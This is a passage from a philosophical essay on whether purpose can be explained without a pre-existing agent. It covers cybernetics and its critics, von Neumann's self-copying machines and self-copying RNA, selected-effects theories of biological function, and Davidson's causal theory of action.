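Requiring feedback excludes the rocket, but Taylor's other objection, that the goal may not exist, applies to feedback in particular. Someone can search the kitchen for matches that ran out last week, and the search is as purposeful as any other, though there are no matches to send back signals.

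The thermostat example suggests an answer. The room never reaches 20 degrees, and nothing anywhere need be at 20 degrees, because the heater responds to the difference between the room's temperature and a setting on the dial. So a goal could be something inside a system that stands for a state of affairs, whether or not that state ever comes about. This seems to deal with the objection, but it places the goal inside the object, and the 1943 method deliberately ignored what is inside the object. We also need to explain what makes a position on the dial stand for 20 degrees. A thermostat's dial does so because the manufacturer calibrated it.

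The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces an example from the reply, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being is driving or the car has suitable sensors and controls. They thought scientists should recognise purpose from behaviour, whatever is behaving. The man on the road can probably treat the two cases alike, since he should jump aside in either. But the police would need to know whose purpose it was, and if the car had no driver they would look for the person who installed the controls.

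In his rejoinder, Taylor proposed that behaviour is purposive when it comes from a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He added that people can know what they want without observing their own behaviour. This account handles the case of the missing matches, because a person can want matches and believe they are there when there are none. But it takes desires and beliefs for granted, so it assumes the kind of agent that a cyberneticist would hope to explain.

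### Jonas on having something at stake

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas focused on whose purpose a machine carries out. He accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo serves its purpose much more flexibly than a hammer does, but the purpose of sinking the ship is still the navy's. Better sensors or predictions would make the torpedo more effective without changing this. Jonas thought that an animal's perception and movement are connected by its wanting something, and that a sensor coupled to a motor lacks this connection. A dog that sees meat crosses the yard because it is hungry. Nothing is at stake for a torpedo if it misses, though the people who launched it may mind.

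Jonas then used metabolism to explain why anything is at stake for the dog. Unlike a machine, an organism must constantly replace the material it is made of in order to exist. Food becomes part of the animal that eats it, whereas petrol passes through an engine without becoming part of it. If this exchange stops for good, the animal dies. Its existence always depends on what it does next, so it has needs in a way that a thermostat set to 20 degrees does not, and it perceives and moves to meet them.

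This is a better reason than Ashby gave for treating survival as the organism's own concern. It can't account for every purpose, since a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet the sting still seems to have been for something. The word "need" is also ambiguous, because Jonas based need on both the physical necessity of constant renewal and an urge to continue. The necessity is chemical and doesn't presuppose a self. But a candle flame also lasts only as long as it takes in new material, and hardly anyone thinks a flame has an urge to go on burning. If the necessity is enough to give something a stake in continuing, flames have one too, and if the urge is also required, the chemistry of metabolism hasn't yet explained that urge.

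Jonas's last step is to explain how we know that the urge is there. In *Is God a Mathematician?* (1951), which he reprinted with the critique in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he imagined how an organism would look to a purely mathematical mind. Such a mind would see particles arriving and leaving while a pattern persisted, much as it would see a wave cross the sea. It would miss that the organism keeps this pattern going for its own sake. According to Jonas, we notice this because we are living bodies ourselves and know need and effort from the inside.

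This step may bring back the self that cybernetics tried to do without, depending on how much it is meant to establish. If it only describes how people come to know things, it is harmless. Someone who had never been hungry might not think to look for hunger in a dog, but the dog's hunger wouldn't depend on anyone's looking. The self involved would then be the observer, as in Kant. But Kant allowed only a distant analogy for guiding research, while Jonas thought our own experience reveals something real in nature.

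But Jonas also held that every organism, down to the amoeba, has some degree of inwardness. On that view, a subject of experience, however faint, is part of what purpose is. Jonas inferred this subject from the human case rather than deriving it from metabolism. That kind of inference is not very reliable, since people also sometimes feel that a car is stubborn or that a storm means them harm.

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) defends Jonas's side without appealing to feeling. Nahas takes the main lesson of Jonas's critique, and of similar ones by other European philosophers, to be that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. Artefacts get their purposes from agents, so it is a mistake to explain agents on the model of artefacts. For Nahas, an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life, which an amoeba can presumably do whether or not it feels anything.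 However, this approach treats agency as something that biologists can observe in organisms, and it explains less about how agency comes about.

In *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Carl Sachs keeps only part of Jonas's argument. He agrees that cybernetics failed to explain purpose, but he thinks that recent theories of biological organisation succeed, and that scientists can use them without Jonas's appeal to lived experience. He leaves open whether a broader philosophy of nature might still need that appeal. This seems the right place to divide the argument, because a physiologist can study how an amoeba depends on its own activity but can't study its inwardness. The division does bring back the problem of the flame, since theorists of self-production, many of whom took up Jonas's account of metabolism, would have to distinguish a flame from a cell by how each is organised.

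## How a machine can copy itself (1948 onwards)

None of the machines that Jonas and the cyberneticists argued about could build another machine. A homing torpedo steers itself, but it comes from a far more complicated factory. In a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself.

### Why it looks impossible

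Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and some lineages have become much more complicated through evolution. But if one machine builds another, we would expect each generation to be simpler than the last. Von Neumann reasoned that the builder must contain a complete description of what it builds, and also the equipment to read the description and carry it out, so we would expect it to be more complicated than its product.

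A further problem is that a self-building machine's plan is one of its parts, so a complete plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on. In von Neumann's later version, which uses a grid of squares, describing a machine that fills a rectangle of 100 squares takes at least 212 squares. If the description counts as part of the machine, there are 312 squares to describe, which takes at least 636. The description is always bigger than the thing it describes, so it can never include itself. This closely resembles the homunculus regress, with plans in place of inner agents.

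### Von Neumann's construction

*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes the setting as an endless lake with loose parts drifting on its surface. Some parts are switches, some are girders, and others can sense, move, cut or join the parts they touch. A zigzag chain of girders serves as a tape, where an extra girder at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0.

The choice of parts affects whether the explanation is circular. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, quotes von Neumann's warning that if the parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". If one of the parts were already an organism, there would be nothing left to explain. Von Neumann thought that about a dozen kinds of simple parts would be enough.

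Let φ(X) be a tape that describes some machine X. The design has three components:

- The constructor, A, builds any machine X from φ(X), using parts that drift past.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape, joint by joint, without carrying out what the tape describes.
- The controller, C, switches on B and then A, attaches a copy of the tape to the new machine, and cuts the two loose.

With an arrow for "produces", the three together do this:

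(A + B + C) + φ(X) → X + φ(X).

If φ(X) describes a lawnmower, the result is a lawnmower with its own description attached. Now suppose the tape describes A + B + C:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The product is the same as the original, tape included, so it can reproduce too. (The constructor uses up the tape it follows, so B must make an extra copy if the parent is to reproduce again.)

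The regress ends because the offspring gets its machinery and its tape in different ways. A reads the tape and builds the machinery. B copies the tape, whatever it describes. The tape therefore has to describe A + B + C but not itself. This also deals with the worry about complexity, because a copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length, including one that describes something more complicated than the copier.

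Von Neumann denied that the argument is circular, because he had specified what A, B and C do with any X before he chose A + B + C as the X. The components also do simpler things than the whole, as the proteins of a swimming bacterium do. A and B can't reproduce themselves, and C only switches them on, ties their products together and cuts them loose.

Von Neumann thought that copying by self-inspection, where a machine examines its own parts and copies them directly, would go wrong in a running machine. Testing a part might set it off and change the thing being copied, whereas a tape stays as it is. The computer scientist Tim Taylor notes in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that others have since designed machines that reproduce by self-inspection. So the tape isn't the only way to avoid the regress, though Taylor thinks it is better suited to evolution.

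### Sentences and programs that print themselves

The same trick works in a single sentence. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The words in quotation marks correspond to the tape. They are printed twice, once without the marks as the new instruction and once with the marks as the new tape. There is no regress because the words contain no quotation of their own.

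Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that whatever a computer can do with the text of a program, some program does with its own text. More exactly, for any computable function g of two inputs, there is a program e whose output on any input y is g(e, y). For example, a program can count its own letters without access to the file that contains it.

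The proof also uses one text in two ways, as a program to run and as an input to that program. For any program t, let S(t) be the program that takes an input y and runs t on the text of t and on y. A computer can produce S(t) from t because this only involves inserting some text. Let d be a program that takes t and y and computes g(S(t), y). The program we want is S(d). Given y, it runs d on the text of d and on y, which gives g(S(d), y).

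So a system can contain and use a description of itself without there first being a self to recognise the description. But this self-reference is limited, because the description does not update when the rest of the system changes. If someone adds "Please" to the front of the self-printing sentence, following it produces the old sentence, without "Please", because the quoted words still describe the original. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, makes a similar point about von Neumann's machine, which passes on changes to its tape but not changes to its body. The tape differs in this way from the self-model that a robot might use to keep track of its own arm.

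### DNA and the grid of squares

Cells also use their descriptions in two ways. Ribosomes translate genetic sequences into proteins, while enzymes called polymerases copy DNA regardless of what it codes for. Von Neumann compared his tape to a gene in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Rocha recounts that the biologist Sydney Brenner later pointed out a mistake by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who in 1944 had described chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. A chromosome cannot build anything by itself, just as von Neumann's tape is useless without a constructor. Offspring inherit a working cell as well as DNA.

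Von Neumann suspected that the comparison was inexact, because a gene probably gives cues rather than a complete description. He was roughly right, since a gene for a protein specifies a chain of amino acids, and the chain's chemistry largely determines how it folds.

Drifting parts are awkward to analyse mathematically, so von Neumann followed a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam and moved his machine to a cellular automaton. This is a grid of squares in which a fixed rule determines each square's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. In von Neumann's version, each square has 29 possible states and four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states, and it builds by extending an arm into blank squares and changing them. Von Neumann died in 1957 with the design unfinished, and Burks completed it. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the machine and its tape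 would have filled about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time.

Umberto Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) describes the first full implementation, which he and Renato Nobili had built the year before. They extended von Neumann's rule slightly so that signals could cross. Their machine goes along its tape several times, copying it bit by bit on one pass and decoding the bits in groups of five on a later one. These groups specify the arm's movements and the states of the new squares. The machine then sends a signal that starts the new machine.

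Pesavento thinks such machines are poor models of living things, partly because they can't tolerate faults. Rocha replies that the fragility comes from the computer implementation and not from von Neumann's scheme, since cells follow the same scheme and are robust. Rocha is probably right that the scheme doesn't require fragility, but cells owe much of their robustness to constant repair, which the scheme doesn't include.

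### RNA that copies RNA

RNA is a chain of units called nucleotides. The order of the units can guide the assembly of a matching chain, and some chains fold into enzymes. Lincoln and Joyce (2009), in *Self-sustained Replication of an RNA Enzyme*, made a pair of RNA enzymes that produce each other from four shorter pieces of RNA. The first enzyme joins two pieces to make the second, and the second joins the other two to make the first. The reaction needs no proteins or temperature changes, and the population doubles in about an hour. Joyce also reports a hundredfold increase in five hours at 42 °C, which works out to a doubling every 45 minutes. The process can continue indefinitely if someone keeps moving a little of the mixture into a fresh supply of pieces.

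By von Neumann's standard, these parts are rather large. Each enzyme makes a single join, and almost all of the sequence is already in the pieces. The same is true of an RNA-based enzyme in *Autocatalytic assembly of a chimeric aminoacyl-RNA synthetase ribozyme* (2025), which speeds up its own assembly from ready-made fragments.

It is much harder for an RNA enzyme to copy itself from very short units. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026) reports that one RNA polymerase can repeatedly copy a different RNA enzyme accurately enough for the copies to still work. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues have come closest to self-copying from short units in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (2026). They searched trillions of random sequences and, after further rounds of mutation and selection, obtained QT45, an enzyme only 45 nucleotides long.

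Copying an RNA chain takes two steps, because the first copy is a complement, like a mould, and only a copy of the complement matches the original. QT45 can do both steps, in separate reactions, in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C. It made its complement from a mixture of all 64 possible three-nucleotide units, with about 94% of the nucleotides correct. To make itself from the complement, it needed a selected set of these units and one ready-made piece of six nucleotides. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% after 72 days.

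These experiments ran into the problem that led von Neumann to prefer a tape. QT45 has to be folded to work as an enzyme but unfolded to be copied. It also tends to stick to its own complement, which makes both strands useless. Von Neumann gave the two jobs to different objects, but in the ice different molecules of the same kind do them. At any moment some are folded and others are open, and the short units help to hold the open ones apart. A completed chain folds into an enzyme through its own chemistry, without a separate constructor.

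Under standard conditions QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days, so roughly a third of it would break down in the 72 days it took to make those few copies. Gianni and colleagues say it will probably have to become more efficient and more accurate before it can sustain its own replication. To persist, a self-copying molecule must copy itself at least as fast as it decays.

### What the copying machine lacks

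Von Neumann's construction assumes only a bounded system and produces another that contains a description of itself. It also improves on the thermostat, whose dial stands for 20 degrees only because the manufacturer calibrated it. The tape describes A + B + C because A builds A + B + C from it, and no observer has to interpret it.

The description does depend on how the constructor, A, responds to it. A constructor that reacted differently to a protruding girder would build something else from the same tape. Rocha points out that any such code also requires a fixed set of parts for its instructions to refer to. The dependence on A isn't viciously circular, because each machine inherits a constructor that matches its tape. But the first constructor and tape also had to match, and von Neumann designed both.

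How much a machine contributes to its own copying also depends on its surroundings. If the rule of a grid turns every square next to a black one black, black squares multiply, but the rule does all the copying. Von Neumann's machine contributes far more, though it still needs an unlimited supply of finished parts, and his first design did not account for fuel. He conceded that by assuming the parts he had left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

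The machine also doesn't keep itself in repair, unlike a mule, which does so but can't reproduce. Von Neumann noted this difference between machines and organisms, remarking that a damaged membrane reconstructs itself but a short-circuited vacuum tube does not.

For anyone looking for goals, the most serious gap is that being copied makes no difference to the machine. It would build something else if someone changed the tape. If the copy is broken, the original is unaffected, and only an observer who expected a working copy would call the result a failure. Jonas could have accepted the whole construction and still attributed its purpose to von Neumann.

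A defender of the machine might look at its descendants instead. Von Neumann showed that the tape can also describe an extra device, D, which plays no part in copying. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but offspring with a change to the description of D can still reproduce and pass the change on. If parts were scarce and one version of D collected them faster, machines with that version would become more common. Each machine would still be indifferent to its fate, but it would have that version of D because of what the device had done for its ancestors.

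## Goals explained by natural selection (1958 onwards)

Living things, like von Neumann's machines, have many of their parts because of what similar parts did for their ancestors. By the 1950s almost all biologists accepted this, but many still avoided the language of goals. Colin Pittendrigh complained that his fellow biologists would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. In 1958 he suggested calling such behaviour "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognise that it was directed at an end without implying that the end had caused it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes teleonomy as an attempt to keep the idea that evolved organisms pursue ends while discarding the idea that evolution follows a plan.

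### Mayr's program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave "teleonomic" a more definite meaning. He called a process teleonomic if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, where it stops. When a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, the stream is the endpoint, and the program is a set of instructions that natural selection has built up in salmon DNA. Feedback helps the salmon correct its course, but Mayr thought this only made the process more precise. He also allowed for "open" programs, which an animal's experience can modify.

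In Mayr's account, the genome replaces the planner's idea that Kant thought people had to imagine. Nobody had to design the genome, and it exists before the salmon sets out, so no future event has to cause a present one.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is as programmed as anything else in the body, yet doesn't seem to have a goal. Okasha adds that the genome isn't much like a program, because which genes are active depends heavily on conditions in and around the cell. Another problem is that fruit flies with a certain mutation grow legs where their antennae should be. Such a fly has followed its own DNA, so if the DNA sets the standard, nothing has gone wrong. Calling the legs a mistake requires a standard from outside that fly's genome.

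### What the heart is for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis of functions that applies to both organs and artefacts. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. Hearts also thump, but they aren't there because they thump, so thumping isn't their function. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote that Wright's article "decisively re-oriented the functions debate", and that much of the work of the next twenty years refined his idea, even when the writers denied it.

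The word "because" in Wright's analysis needed refining. A heart can pump only once it exists, so its pumping can't explain how it got there, as with Kreines's tiger and its claws. The obvious solution is to say that the heart is there because earlier hearts pumped, but Wright didn't want to reduce his analysis to a claim about the past.

Wright's analysis also assigns functions to things that have none. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine, breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Wright's analysis therefore makes releasing gas the leak's function.

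The selected-effects theory deals with both problems by appealing to ancestry. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander argues that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Millikan's definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) is broader and also covers words, customs and tools. Roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because those earlier things did F. The leak in the hose has no function because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks.

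Suppose, for example, that the hearts of some early fish varied in how well they pumped. Fish with stronger hearts got more oxygen to their muscles and left more offspring, which inherited the genes for building such hearts. Pumping also made noise, but a silent heart that pumped as well would have spread just the same, and a heart that thumped without pumping would have killed its owner. So pumping, unlike the noise, helps to explain why there are hearts today. Doctors can now save patients by listening for faulty valves, but this use of heart sounds is too recent to explain why people have hearts.

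### A standard that nobody sets

Millikan thinks the main advantage of defining function by history is that it explains how a thing can be defective. The philosopher Robert Cummins had defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On that definition, clouds may have the function of making rain within the water cycle, though clouds have no purpose. A heart too diseased to pump can't have the function of pumping, because it contributes no pumping, yet we call it a diseased heart because it is supposed to pump.

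Millikan groups a diseased heart with working hearts, even if it can't pump, because it descends through copied genes from hearts that pumped, and exists because they pumped. Resemblance to working hearts isn't enough, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being a defective oar. Nor can we appeal to what most hearts do. In some species, most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, yet attracting one is still what the displays are for.

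This is true even if nobody wants the blood to circulate. The standard consists of facts about how hearts came to exist, and a heart can fall short of it without anyone noticing. The theory also helps with two earlier problem cases. If natural selection favoured the reflexes that steady blood pressure because they kept it at a safe level, then reflexes that maintain a damaging level are malfunctioning, whatever the doctor prefers. And a honeybee's sting has a function even though using it usually kills the bee, because stinging protected nestmates that carried many of the same genes.

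Critics objected that the theory can't be what people mean by "function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* quotes William Harvey, who described the heart's chief function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Millikan replies that she isn't analysing what people have in mind. Just as people recognised water long before chemists discovered it was H₂O, Harvey could recognise functions without knowing what they were. Neander thought it was a mistake to defend the theory by rejecting the analysis of concepts, which she considered important to the philosophy of science. Either defence seems enough to answer the objection about Harvey.

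### Swampman and the first of its kind

If functions depend on ancestry, something with no ancestors has no functions. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying him as he stood nearby and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson was interested in thought, and he denied that Swampman could recognise anybody, since Swampman had never met anybody before. Millikan tests her theory of functions with a similar case, in which scattered molecules happen to come together and form your exact double. According to her theory, the double's heart isn't for pumping blood, its eyes aren't for seeing, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. Nothing about the double can be defective, because it "falls under no norms".

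Millikan accepts that most people will find this hard to believe. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which competent speakers have often taken for gold. In the real world, she argues, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever appeared without the right sort of history. Complex and useful organisation is therefore a reliable sign of purpose, but it isn't what makes something have a purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

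The comparison is only partly convincing. A chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing the sample, but no examination would distinguish the double's heart from yours. Millikan can reply that some differences are historical, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. That makes her position coherent. But if the double collapsed because its heart valve leaked, something would have gone badly wrong for it, and Millikan's theory gives us no way to say what.

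The problem arises in real cases too, because every inherited trait had a first appearance. Suppose a mutation changes an enzyme in one bacterium so that it breaks down an antibiotic, and the cell survives a dose that kills its neighbours. On the selection account, only its descendants' enzymes have the function of breaking down the antibiotic, even though the original enzyme does exactly the same thing. Hegel's account had the same odd result for the first cell and its daughter.

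Millikan has a partial answer to the problem of novelty. She allows for derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. A tool built on a completely new principle can be a can opener, even a broken one, because its maker was trying to produce a can opener. She extends this to learned behaviour and to thoughts. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains why thoughts need derived functions. Millikan ties what a thought is about to functions, and critics object that people can think about things that had no relevance to their evolution. If the mechanisms of learning have the function of producing useful new thoughts, those thoughts can inherit functions from them. But the bacterium's mutation was a copying error, and nothing in the cell had the function of producing it, so on Millikan's theory the first enzyme was useful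 but had no function.

That is acceptable if the aim is to explain why biologists classify traits as they do, but it is more of a problem if we want to know what an organism is trying to do now, because the first resistant cell seems to survive in the same way as its daughters.

### Can the ancestors' standard be the organism's own?

The selected-effects theory does much better than cybernetics at explaining goals that no one set. A thermostat's target comes from a householder, whereas the heart has a function that nobody gave it. It isn't clear, though, that a standard is an organism's own just because no one else supplied it.

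Millikan suspects that people resist explaining purposes by evolutionary history because they take conscious intention as their model of purpose. They assume that what they intend is simply present to their minds, and evolutionary history obviously isn't. She points out that several philosophers have rejected this assumption. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, for instance, argued that what people mean by a word depends partly on their relations to the world outside their heads. If so, it is hard to see why relations to the past should be ruled out. This seems right as a general point, since being somebody's daughter is a fact about a woman even though it depends entirely on the past.

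Natural selection sometimes favours traits that harm the organism, and this is a better reason for doubt. Okasha describes males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that carry an unusual X chromosome. Genes on that chromosome disrupt the production of sperm carrying a Y, which leaves the male with far fewer viable sperm, but the trait spread because it benefits the chromosome. On the selected-effects theory, those genes can have the function of destroying Y-bearing sperm, but it would be strange to call this one of the fly's goals. A part of an organism can therefore have a function that is not a goal of the whole organism.

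Okasha calls the missing ingredient "unity of purpose". An ant infected with a parasitic fluke feeds itself normally by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This is good for the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, and bad for the ant. Most organisms are less divided, because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes. Their traits mostly contribute to surviving and reproducing, so biologists can usefully treat each organism as an agent with that goal. In Okasha's view this captures a real pattern in nature, even where the talk of wanting is metaphorical. (A honeybee that eats another worker's eggs doesn't literally want the queen's offspring to thrive.)

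### The goals of whole organisms

It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights would suggest that they aim for a constant brightness, but Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but the function would still differ from the goal.

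Nagel tried to identify goal-directedness by two features of behaviour, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances and keeps heading for its goal, and plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points and by different means. The regulation of water in human blood has both features, since the body returns the level to about 90 per cent after a person drinks or sweats. But a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha finds it obscure and thinks that attempts of this kind have failed. They also have trouble explaining the behaviour of a salmon whose home stream has dried up, as the 1943 account of feedback did with a person searching for matches that aren't there.

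Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything objective in common, it is probably an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. But he doubts that this covers everything biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. If it doesn't, people may be grouping these processes together only because each one reminds them of someone trying to do something.

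*Rethinking Functions* reverses Millikan's order of explanation by defining functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, including survival and reproduction. Swampman's heart would then have a function as soon as it began to keep him alive. But this account needs an independent explanation of why survival is a goal, which organisational theories try to provide.

### Goals that come from outside

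Babcock and McShea's field theory, in *Agency as Internal Control*, instead locates the source of goal-directedness in the surroundings. It holds that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it. Their main example is a dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung and must get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. The beetle keeps to a straight course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. It steers by polarised light in the sky, and when researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles couldn't find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that the beetle's nervous system is necessary but can't supply the guidance, because nothing inside the beetle carries fresh information about which way to go.

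Babcock and McShea adopt Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, without his extra condition. Nahas and Sachs report that McShea and a colleague, Lee, measured persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much longer its path becomes when it starts further away. Both come in degrees, so Babcock and McShea can accept that a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, with gravity as the guiding field.

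Babcock and McShea explain agency separately, as control by fields inside the organism. A swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current has no agency in that movement, but one who swims out to escape noisy children does, because the wants that direct the muscles are larger patterns of activity in the swimmer's own brain. Surprisingly, this implies that an *E. coli* bacterium climbing a food gradient has less agency than one wandering where there is no gradient, since the gradient partly controls the first bacterium's movement. Babcock and McShea accept this and note that the bacterium with more agency will starve.

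Field theorists are right that a bacterium can't find sugar without information from outside. But the field doesn't seem to determine the goal. The same gradient would guide the cell away if someone reversed its response to sugar. Babcock and McShea concede that predicting whether something will behave in a goal-directed way requires knowing its internal mechanism as well as the field. Their theory also provides no standard of failure, since a rock that lodges halfway down a well hasn't done anything wrong. The theory doesn't presuppose a subject, but its account of agency needs a boundary between the organism and its surroundings, which Babcock and McShea admit can be hard to draw for an ant colony, for example.

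### Borrowed rewards

Engineers face a version of the same question when they train programs by reinforcement learning. The program receives a number, called the reward, that depends on the results of its actions, and it learns to act in ways that increase the reward. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) argue that such a program has no agency of its own, because the engineer who chose the reward set the program's standard of success. Rewarding the program for curiosity doesn't change this, since an engineer has to design that reward too.

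Hamidi and Deacon think evolution doesn't explain where the norms behind an animal's rewards come from. We can explain the rewards by the levels its body has to maintain, such as its temperature or blood sugar, and explain those levels by evolution. But evolution has no goals, so it can't be the agent that supplies them. Evolution also requires things that already survive and reproduce, and it doesn't explain where the first of these came from. Hamidi and Deacon therefore look for the origin of norms in chemistry that maintains and rebuilds itself.

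A selectionist can answer that it is a mistake to look for a bearer of the norm. The authority of an engineer's reward comes from what the engineer wants, so we then have to explain the engineer. Natural selection needs no prior goal, because it begins with differences in how often things get copied. After enough copying, there are parts that exist because of what earlier parts did. Those parts can fail even if nobody ever wanted them to succeed. If this is what a norm is, no further self is needed to own it.

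This seems to me a good answer to the charge of regress. Selection requires things that reproduce, but they need only be bounded systems, and RNA can copy RNA without having any goals. Hamidi and Deacon are right that the origin of such systems still needs explaining, but this gap in our account of the history of life doesn't show that the explanation of functions presupposes an agent.

The selected-effects theory is less satisfying as an explanation of why failure matters to the organism. Under the theory, a stopped heart has failed to do what hearts are for, but a trait that spread despite harming its bearer also fails when it stops doing what it was selected for. Selectionists can decline to explain anything more, on the grounds that "mattering to the organism" reintroduces the subject that the theory was meant to do without. Hamidi and Deacon think failure can matter to an organism without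 presupposing a subject, because a system that must keep rebuilding itself has something to lose whether or not it feels anything.

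## Whether a person's action needs an agent over and above its causes (1963 onwards)

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that the reasons people give for acting are not causes. On their view, if Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, his decision made sense of the kneeling but didn't cause it. Donald Davidson did the most to overturn this consensus, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which supplies the example. If Davidson was right that reasons are causes, a person's action might be a chain of events like any other, with no need for an agent who starts it.

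### Reasons as causes

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson said that someone who acts for a reason wants, or otherwise favours, actions of a certain kind and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Unknown to her, a prowler outside sees the light and learns that she is at home. Davidson held that she does only one thing, which we can describe in several ways. With the same movement of her finger, she intentionally flips the switch and unintentionally alerts the prowler. In his view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description.

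Davidson's main argument for treating reasons as causes was that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt. He is fond of her, and he would also like to inherit her house. Either reason would justify the visit, but perhaps only one explains it. Davidson thought the reason that explains the visit is the one that caused it, and that his opponents couldn't account for the "because" in "He visited her because he was fond of her" without treating the reason as a cause.

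The theory that grew out of this article became the standard one. It holds that an action is behaviour that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Like Richard Taylor's 1950 account of purpose, it takes beliefs and desires for granted, but it doesn't add a special act of will or a self that does the willing. Davidson also thought that every mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones.

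### The climber

Ten years later Davidson described a case that shows why a desire and belief have to cause an action "in the right way". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would have justified, but he didn't let go intentionally.

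Requiring that the desire and belief first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold doesn't solve the problem, because that want could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if it is to be intentional. This gap is serious because, if we can fill it only by saying "in the way that happens when an agent acts on reasons", the theory assumes the agent it was supposed to explain.

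A more promising answer is that the right kind of cause continues to control the movement. A climber who lets go on purpose would probably tighten his grip again if the other man found a foothold, whereas the unnerved climber's hand would open anyway. This kind of control resembles negative feedback, and we can describe it without mentioning an agent.

Some cases remain unsettled. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby considers a neuroscientist who intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. She thinks that if anyone raised the arm, it was the neuroscientist. Now suppose the neuroscientist faithfully carries out everything the man tries to do, so that the man's reasons still control the arm. It is less clear who raised the arm in this case. If a machine did the neuroscientist's job, we would probably call it a prosthesis and say that the man had raised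 his arm. So some of the difficulty may come from borderline cases rather than from something missing in the explanation.

Davidson gave up hope of defining intentional action in this way, but he still thought it involves nothing except beliefs, desires and the actions they cause. These views are compatible, just as a traffic jam contains nothing besides vehicles even though we can't define a jam by listing where each vehicle is.

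### The disappearing agent

In the standard theory of action, reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement. David Velleman complained in 1992 that in this theory "the person serves merely as the arena for these events" and doesn't seem to do anything. Clarke points out in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"* that Velleman still accepted that the theory gives sufficient conditions for action, and thought it left out only the fullest kind of human action. For example, someone might insult a friend because of a resentment they hadn't noticed, and say afterwards that it was the resentment speaking. A desire and a belief caused the insult, but the person took little part in it.

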